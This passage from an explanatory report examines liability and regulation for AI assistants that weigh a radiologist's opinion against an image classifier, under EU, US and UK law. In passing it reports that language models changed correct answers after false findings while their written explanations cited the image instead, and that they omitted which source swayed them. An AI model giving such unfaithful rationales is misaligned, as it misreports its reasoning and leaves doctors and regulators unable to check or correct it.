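Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given partly flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points. The physicians were free to ignore the AI, but about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether partly flawed advice was worse than none.

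Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 27 radiologists who read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Even an expert who signs a report may therefore be a weak safeguard against a wrong recommendation.

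*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Combinations tended to beat both when the people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was more accurate. This suggests that a doctor's review could add less, or even do harm, as models improve.

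A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, cited by Medical Economics, found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026), an assistant ranked the right diagnosis first in 57.3% of 82 difficult hormone cases. Five junior specialists all improved when they revised their own diagnoses after reading its output, but their final accuracy, between 47.6% and 56.1%, was still below the assistant's. Some of the six other doctors who had its output from the start were more accurate than the assistant.

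### How jurors see a doctor who disagreed with AI

Because real verdicts are scarce, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. The researchers varied what they told jurors about AI.

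| What the jurors learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and its all-clears are wrong at a stated rate | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every row. The radiologist in the lung case is in a similar position to the one in the last row, because the jury would hear that an algorithm had found what the radiologist dismissed. The treating doctor's position is less clear, because one AI system had contradicted the decision and another had supported it, and the study did not include that combination.

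In a follow-up with 282 people, described by Penn State, the AI always found the bleed and the radiologist always missed it. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in their duty when the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after. Participants read a short summary instead of sitting through a trial with expert witnesses, so these percentages are a poor guide to real verdicts. The difference between them is more informative, and it gives hospitals a legal reason to have doctors form a view before they see the AI's.

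They also give doctors a reason to defer to the algorithm. Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, warned that if a doctor disagrees with AI and is wrong, "this will be used against you". *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) likewise reports research that found a greater risk of losing a malpractice suit. A doctor could avoid that risk by investigating every flag, but 180 of every 270 patients flagged by the classifier in the earlier example are healthy. A doctor who follows the algorithm for legal safety also no longer provides an independent check on it.

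### The EU's Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes it easier to sue the companies behind an assistant. EU member states must apply its rules from 9 December 2026. A manufacturer must compensate people harmed by a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data.

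The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) states in its recitals, which explain the reasons for each rule, that software is a product even when people use it over the internet, and that developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. Discrimination and purely financial loss don't trigger liability under the directive, so an applicant wrongly refused a loan could not rely on it.

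In the lung case, if a vendor combined the language model and the classifier into one product, the vendor is the assistant's manufacturer. If the hospital's own staff combined them, the hospital may be the manufacturer, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. Public funding alone would not exempt the hospital. The language model's developer can be liable for a defective component, but not if it proves that the defect came from the design of the product around the model, such as a prompt that instructed the model to prefer the radiologist.

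Under the directive, a manufacturer can be liable to the patient even when a doctor signed the conclusion. That liability does not shrink because somebody else's mistake contributed to the harm, and a contract can't exclude it. The recitals add that warnings can't make a defective product safe, so a notice that doctors must verify every output would not protect the manufacturer by itself. The manufacturer could still try to recover some of the money from the doctor or hospital under national law.

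The patient still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier:

1. If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit this to what is necessary and can protect trade secrets.
2. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product obviously malfunctioned, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm. A missing log counts if the law required one.
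3. If the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
4. If proof remains excessively difficult because of technical complexity, the patient needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The patient does not have to explain how the AI works.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. In the lung case, the assistant probably did not obviously malfunction by siding with a radiologist, since competent doctors often do the same. The patient would have a better chance with the fourth rule, especially if the disclosed test results showed that the assistant rejected most of the classifier's correct warnings.

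A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless national law removes this defence. The defence looks weak for a new aggregator, because researchers have already published experiments on content steering and missed corrections.

The new rules apply only to products put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. An assistant that a hospital installed earlier stays under the 1985 directive, unless someone later modifies it substantially. Replacing the underlying language model might count as such a modification if it increased the risk and changed the assistant's performance in a way not foreseen in the original risk assessment.

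Some countries are also late in passing laws to implement the directive. Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Until a country passes its law, a patient generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

National law still governs claims that a doctor or hospital was negligent. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but the European Commission withdrew it. Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were split in October over whether to bring such rules back.

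### Doctor, hospital or developer

There are good reasons to hold the treating doctor responsible. Unlike the model's developer, the doctor can examine the patient, phone the radiologist or order another test. If the patient's file contained a scan from two years earlier that showed no scar, a doctor who didn't look at it has little excuse. Having one licensed and insured person answer for the decision also keeps defendants from blaming one another. If doctors had no liability, some would probably read less carefully before signing.

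However, the doctor has little control over how the model weighs the opinions and can't see the weights. The written rationale may not help, since models often leave out that a source changed their answer. The hospital chooses the model, the prompt, whether the doctor or the model gives an opinion first, and how long the doctor has to review the result. The developer can test the model on thousands of cases. If a bad weighting harms 50 patients who each have a different doctor, each doctor sees what looks like one unlucky case, and only the hospital or the developer can notice the pattern.

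Making developers pay for every error would go too far in the other direction. A company that sells a general-purpose model can't foresee every hospital's prompt, and might respond by forbidding medical use.

It seems fairest to hold liable whoever could most easily have prevented each error. The doctor should answer for ignoring the old scan, and the radiologist for a careless reading. The hospital should answer if it never tested the assistant or gave the doctor no time to review its output. The developer should answer if it knew the model usually disregarded correct warnings and didn't tell its customers.

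The American Medical Association also divides responsibility among physicians, developers and healthcare organisations, in a brief described in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). The association represents physicians, so it has an interest in spreading the liability, but the division is sensible. Some doctors want to go further and be shielded from liability for AI mistakes, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). A complete shield would remove a doctor's legal incentive to look for the old scan. A narrower one could protect doctors who formed their own view and recorded why they accepted the model's conclusion.

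### Records needed to reconstruct an error

None of these distinctions can be applied without records, and a hospital has to create most of them when it uses the assistant.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The full prompt, with the order and labels of the opinions | Whether the wording favoured one source |
| The original report from the radiologist and output from the classifier, with times and what each had seen | Whether the opinions were independent and the model reported them correctly |
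| The model's unaided answer | Whether an opinion changed the model's conclusion |
| Versions and settings of the model, classifier and prompt | Which system an expert should rerun |
| The model's complete output and what appeared on the doctor's screen | Whether the doctor could see that the sources disagreed |
| The doctor's own view before reading the output, and any later changes | Whether the doctor reviewed the case or just signed |
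| Test results and known faults at the time | What the hospital and the developer knew |
| The later diagnosis and treatment | Whether the conclusion was wrong and what harm followed |

The model's unaided answer helps explain why its final answer was wrong. If the model first identified a tumour and then adopted the radiologist's mistaken opinion that it was a scar, that would support a claim that it defers too much to clinicians. If it identified a scar from the start and kept that answer despite the classifier's correction, that would support a claim that it gives the classifier too little weight.

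An expert could then rerun the case with one input changed. Suppose the model recommends waiting in 96 of 100 reruns with the original inputs, in 20 of 100 without the radiologist's opinion, and in 98 of 100 without the classifier's flag. Then the radiologist's opinion was probably decisive, and the flag made almost no difference. This explains the recommendation, but proving that the model is defective would take similar tests on other cases.

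A hospital can rerun a case only if the old model still exists. Chanda and colleagues chose a model with openly available weights partly because a clinic can keep a fixed version of it, which they say is impossible with models available only through a company's online service. A hospital that uses such a service should save the unaided answer and several repeats when it first runs the case, because it may not be able to produce them later.

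The records also have to be kept for years. Under the European Union directive, a patient has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation generally ends ten years after the product went on the market or into service, but lasts up to 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear. A hospital might prefer not to keep evidence that a patient could use against it, but a court would presume that the assistant was defective if the hospital was its manufacturer and failed to disclose relevant evidence or keep logs that the law requires.

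A record of the doctor's first opinion may be the doctor's most useful protection, because the mock jurors judged a radiologist much less harshly when the radiologist had read the scan before seeing the AI's result. But it may not improve the decision itself. Bihorac cites an experiment in which 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI became less and less reliable, and recording their own judgment first did not improve their overall accuracy.

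## What medical-device rules and the EU AI Act require

Regulators can demand evidence before an assistant reaches a hospital, whereas a lawsuit comes after the harm. Suppose a company sells the assistant from the opening example, a language model that reads an image classifier's output and a radiologist's note and recommends a diagnosis. In the United States it is probably a medical device, though a modest redesign might take it outside the device rules. In the European Union it is almost certainly both a medical device and a high-risk AI system. Neither the US nor the EU rules expressly require the company to show that the assistant's diagnoses are more accurate than the classifier's alone.

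### Four criteria in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device, but section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes software that supports clinicians' decisions if the software meets four criteria. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding FDA guidance reissued on January 29, explains how the agency interprets these criteria.

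| Criterion | What the software must do | Probable result for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Section 520(o)(1)(E) | Not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or signal | Passes if the model receives only text |
| 2. Section 520(o)(1)(E)(i) | Display, analyse or print medical information | Passes if the classifier is legally marketed and the assistant uses its output as labelled |
| 3. Section 520(o)(1)(E)(ii) | Support or provide recommendations to a health professional | Fails if it gives one diagnosis, but may pass with a ranked list |
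| 4. Section 520(o)(1)(E)(iii) | Let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on it | Doubtful, because the weighting is implicit |

The classifier is a device. Example 13 in section V.C of the guidance covers software that highlights abnormalities in an image and assesses how severe the disease is. It is harder to determine whether the language model that reads the classifier's output is also a device.

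### Does reading the classifier's output count as analysing the image?

If the language model receives only a diagnostic algorithm's result, that result probably counts as medical information under the guidance. Section IV(2) gives a radiology report and "summary information about the output of legally marketed CAD software" as examples of medical information. CAD is computer-aided detection or diagnosis, and the sample summary is "twelve CAD annotations are present".

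Another example, in section IV(3), is software that turns a radiologist's findings into a summary with a diagnostic recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements against this software, but would if it also analysed the image. A company that gives the model the scan along with the two opinions therefore has a device, even if the model uses the scan very little.

The guidance is less clear about a model that judges between the two opinions. Under section IV(1), software fails the image criterion if it interprets the "clinical implications or clinical relevance" of an image. An aggregator that classifies a flagged shadow as a tumour or an old scar does something similar, although it doesn't process the image itself. It is probably interpreting two reports about the image instead. If interpreting a report counted as interpreting the image, the FDA would seem to have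 little reason to list a radiology report as medical information.

Whether the assistant is a device also depends on the form of the diagnostic algorithm's output. An electrocardiogram waveform is still a "pattern" when it comes from an FDA-cleared device, so software that analyses it is a device (example 19). By the same reasoning, a heat map of suspicious areas would probably count as an image, while the word "flagged" would not.

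The classifier's labelling can also be a problem, because the FDA generally treats a device's results as medical information only when they are used consistently with the labelling it requires. The federal regulation 21 CFR 892.2070, republished by FindLaw, covers programs that mark possible lung nodules on X-rays. These programs are meant to direct a clinician's attention during image reading, not to replace a radiologist's review. An assistant that counts such a mark as evidence against the radiologist's opinion is arguably using it for a different purpose, and could then fail the medical-information criterion. A company in doubt can ask the FDA for a determination under section 513(g) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

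### One diagnosis or a ranked list

Software that gives a specific diagnosis fails the third criterion. The FDA makes an allowance when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its example in section IV(3) is a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable".

That allowance is least likely to cover an aggregator when its sources disagree. In the earlier calculation, a patient whom the classifier flagged and the radiologist cleared had a 10% probability of disease. A doctor could not call a 10% chance of cancer highly improbable, so a bare recommendation to treat the shadow as a scar would probably not qualify.

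The company could instead have the model rank several diagnoses. A prioritised list meets the criterion, as long as the company doesn't intend it to replace or direct the clinician's judgment. But this redesign could change the product's legal status much more than its influence on doctors, because the model would still weigh the two opinions to decide the order, and a busy doctor might read only the first line.

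Urgent uses are harder to exempt, because the clinician has little time to review anything. Example 27 is software that reads a radiologist's findings and other patient information and indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient. It is a device even though it never analyses the scan. Software that analyses patient information and raises an alarm for sepsis (example 11) is also a device, and it closely resembles the San Diego system. Clinicians usually have more time when the finding is a shadow on the lung.

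### Reviewing the basis of an implicit weighting

For software to meet the independent-review criterion, the FDA recommends in section IV(4) that the software or its labelling identify the inputs, describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm, and report clinical study results. It also recommends that the output show which data are missing or unexpected.

Example 31, the closest to the assistant, is software that reads a patient's record, including the findings of a mammography report, and lists follow-up options. The FDA considers it a device because the clinician can't tell which information the software used, lacks details about the development and validation data, and can't learn "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

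For the assistant, the key variables include the two opinions. Displaying both, along with each source's track record, is easy, but showing which opinion decided the answer is much harder. In the imaging audit, when models reversed a correct answer after a false finding, their explanations usually cited the image as the reason. A doctor who reviews such an explanation does not see the basis for the recommendation. The company could instead rerun each case with one opinion changed and show how the recommendation changes.

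An FDA official said at a public briefing in March that software using a language model "may meet this criterion" if it sufficiently enables independent review. The briefing is transcribed in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). The official added that the agency has no specific recommendations on usability tests for this, though it may ask for such evidence. These answers leave open whether a fluent but incomplete rationale would be enough. A company has some room to argue that it would, because the statutory wording concerns what the company intends the software to do.

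Whether the assistant meets all four criteria matters to the hospital as well as the company. If it does, the FDA won't review it as a device, and doctors could start using it before anyone outside the company has tested the weighting.

### Planned updates

If the assistant is a medical device, the company needs FDA authorisation to sell it and may need a new authorisation after a significant change. A *predetermined change control plan*, which section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows, reduces the number of new applications. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains that the FDA authorises the planned changes as part of the original application. The current version of the guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

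Vecchione writes in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that a plan should describe the changes, explain how the company will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. For example, the company might plan to retrain the classifier on images from a new scanner and commit to a set of test cases and a minimum score. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that changes outside the plan can still require a new application.

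A plan for replacing the language model should limit missed corrections and harmful acceptances as well as set a minimum overall accuracy. In the chemical plant, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 reached almost the same combined accuracy but responded to the classifier in opposite ways, so a plan that set only a minimum accuracy could let a company swap one for the other.

Other companies can also change the assistant. If the classifier's maker has its own authorised plan, it can update the classifier within that plan, and the new version may make errors that the language model handles badly. The language model's developer may update the model or withdraw a version. The FDA has asked the public how it should treat changes that a model's developer initiates, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics.

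### High-risk status in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, has no counterpart to the four US criteria, so the assistant isn't exempt just because the doctor can review its reasoning. Rule 11 in Annex VIII puts software that informs diagnostic decisions in class IIa or higher. The software is in class III, the strictest, if those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm, as a missed lung cancer could. An independent organisation called a notified body has to assess any product in class IIa or higher.

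That assessment also helps determine whether a system is high-risk under the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by the laws listed in Annex I and needs a third-party assessment. Section A of that annex includes the medical device rules, and Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that a political agreement in May 2026 confirmed, after some doubt, that they would stay there. The industry had wanted a single set of rules, and in *AI Act deal lands* (2026), MedTech Europe complains that industrial AI won an exemption and medical devices did not.

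The Act's main duties leave several gaps for an aggregator.

| Subject | Provision | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Article 15(1) and (3) | An appropriate level of accuracy, with the figures in the instructions for use | How accurate, and compared with what |
| Logs | Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Automatic records of events, which the company and the hospital keep for at least six months | Whether to record each source's opinion and the model's unaided answer |
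| Human oversight | Articles 14 and 26(2) | Trained people who can interpret and override the output and who know about automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on it | Whether those people actually catch errors |
| Explanation | Articles 13 and 86 | Instructions that help the hospital interpret the output, and for some systems an explanation to the person affected | Whether the explanation has to reflect the real influence of each source |

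Six months is a short time to keep logs when an injured patient has three years to sue under the Product Liability Directive. The oversight rule in Article 14 also depends on people being able to catch the system's errors, but it sets no minimum for how many they must catch. In the experiment with dermatology physicians, doctors who saw the assistant's citations stopped only about a third of its errors.

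A patient would usually have no right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, because it covers high-risk systems that Annex III lists by use, whereas the assistant is high-risk as a medical device. Emergency triage is an exception, since Annex III lists it in point 5(d). A patient sent home from hospital on a triage model's advice could therefore have a stronger claim to an explanation than one whose tumour the assistant wrongly ruled out.

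The EU AI Act treats updates roughly as the American plans do. Under Article 3(23), a change that the company foresaw in its original assessment is not a "substantial modification", so the Act doesn't require a new assessment for it. The separate rules on changes in medical-device law still apply.

### Which date applies

The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

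| Type of high-risk system | Examples | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Listed by use, Article 6(2) and Annex III | Credit scoring, help for judges, emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a regulated product, Article 6(1) and Annex I | Medical devices, machinery, toys | 2 August 2028 |

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the 2027 date, and CMS, another law firm, gives both. The assistant falls under the 2028 date, a year later than originally planned (Chen, 2026, *EU AI Act medical device August 2028 deadline*). The Medical Device Regulation already applies. Under Article 111(2), the AI Act's high-risk duties generally apply to systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly, so replacing the language model could bring an older assistant under them.

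The rules for medical devices may change again. DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape*, written before the Omnibus became law, describes a separate European Commission proposal that would take the devices out of the high-risk rules unless the Commission later put them back.

Whether AI used in credit or courts is classified as high-risk depends on its use. Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* explains that Annex III, point 5(b), covers AI that evaluates a person's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud. This would include a model that combines a credit score with a loan officer's note. Point 8(a) covers AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law. Article 86 applies to both, so a refused borrower could ask the lender to explain the model's role in the decision. The GDPR rules applied in the SCHUFA case are separate and already in force.

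### British and WHO guidance

In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 would also cover the assistant, because it is intended for diagnosis. In July 2026, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published *Ambient voice technology enabled products*, its guidance on software that turns clinical conversations into text. According to MedDeviceGuide's *MHRA ambient voice technology (AVT) AI scribe medical device qualification guide*, the agency no longer presumes that such a product is a device if it only transcribes, summarises, drafts letters or suggests codes for a clinician to review.

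The guidance concerns speech products, so it applies to an aggregator only by analogy. Applying it this way is difficult because a company could describe its product as only summarising the radiologist's note and the classifier's result, even though summarising two opinions can involve weighing them. Regulators would need to examine what the product writes as well as how the company describes it. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*, on a workshop about language models, warns that a manufacturer's intent doesn't always determine the model's output.

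The MHRA's AI Airlock programme tests regulatory approaches on real products. In the second phase, the MHRA found that a language model's behaviour "can shift significantly without explicit design changes" (*Advancing AI regulation in healthcare*, 2026). It also concluded that performance thresholds should reflect clinical importance as well as statistical significance. For an aggregator, this would mean counting missed tumours and unnecessary scans separately. An NHS England team used the programme to explore how a language model tool could develop within the rules (Templeman-Coleman, *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock*, 2026).

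The World Health Organization's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) gives non-binding advice on large multimodal models, which accept several kinds of input, such as text and images. It warns that automation bias may lead professionals to overlook errors or delegate decisions improperly, according to CGTN Africa's *WHO issues AI ethics and governance guidance for large multi-modal models*. The WHO wants governments to regulate these models in healthcare whatever their level of risk, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*. US law is narrower, because a ranked list can fall outside its device rules if the basis for the list is visible.

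### Approved parts and an untested combination

Suppose a hospital uses a language model that qualifies as non-device software to combine a licensed radiologist's opinion with the output of an FDA-cleared classifier. Each part is lawful, but no regulator has examined the combined conclusion that doctors will read. That conclusion may be less accurate than the classifier's output alone, as it was in the chemical plant.

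The FDA's decision-support guidance doesn't settle whether the classifier's clearance extends to this use. For products with both device and non-device functions, the guidance refers to section 520(o)(2) and a separate policy on products with several functions. Under that approach, the agency assesses the safety and effectiveness of the device function. When a company sells a classifier together with the language model that reads its output, it is unclear whether the two count as one function or two.

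Section 14.1 of Annex I to the EU Medical Device Regulation requires that when a device is intended for use with other devices, the whole combination be safe and not impair their specified performance. A language model assistant that turns a diagnostic algorithm's correct warnings into wrong conclusions arguably breaks this rule, though its manufacturer could reply that the algorithm's own output is unchanged. Under Article 22(4), a combination of devices that is incompatible with their original intended purposes counts as a new device and needs its own assessment.

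The FDA may be moving in the same direction. In August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that proposes no change in policy. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes the paper's proposal to assess such devices somewhat as the medical profession assesses clinicians. The FDA would evaluate the product that users see, not the underlying language model alone. A model developer could file confidential information about its model for device makers to rely on, but Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that this would not authorise the model for any medical use. The device maker would still have to show that the complete device is safe and effective.

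Regulators have little precedent for these assistants. MedTech Dive reported in September that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics points to a device from UpDoc, cleared by the FDA in December 2025, in which a language model conducts the conversation while a fixed protocol determines the result. Both accounts may be right, since a cleared device isn't necessarily on sale. The UpDoc clearance is a weak precedent for a model that chooses between a specialist's opinion and an algorithm's output.

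### Comparison with the better source

No provision described here expressly requires a company to compare the assistant's combined answer with the more accurate of its sources. The AI Act requires accuracy figures but does not specify a comparator. According to Innolitics, the FDA's discussion paper suggests comparing open-ended outputs with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. An assistant could pass that test and still make diagnosis less accurate. If the median clinician is right in 70% of cases, the assistant in 78% and the classifier alone in 84%, the assistant beats the clinician by 8 percentage points, but a hospital that already has the classifier loses 6 points of accuracy by adding the assistant.

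Several of the tests that Innolitics lists from the discussion paper would still be useful for an aggregator, including repeated runs, changes in the order of inputs, calibration, and checks of whether a model detects a tool's errors. They would detect some causes of bad weighting but would not measure how much harm it does. The discussion paper has drawn more than 500 comments with competing views, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

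Existing law gives regulators a basis for asking how an aggregator compares with its classifier alone. Article 61(3) of the Medical Device Regulation requires a clinical evaluation to consider the available alternatives. The article refers to treatment options, but a notified body could count the classifier alone as an alternative. In the United States, most devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the company shows under section 513(i) that its product is as safe and effective as one already on sale. The company proposes the product for comparison. If it chose the classifier and the FDA agreed that the intended uses matched, the ordinary rules would require the comparison. But a company whose aggregator does worse than its classifier would have a strong reason to propose a different product.
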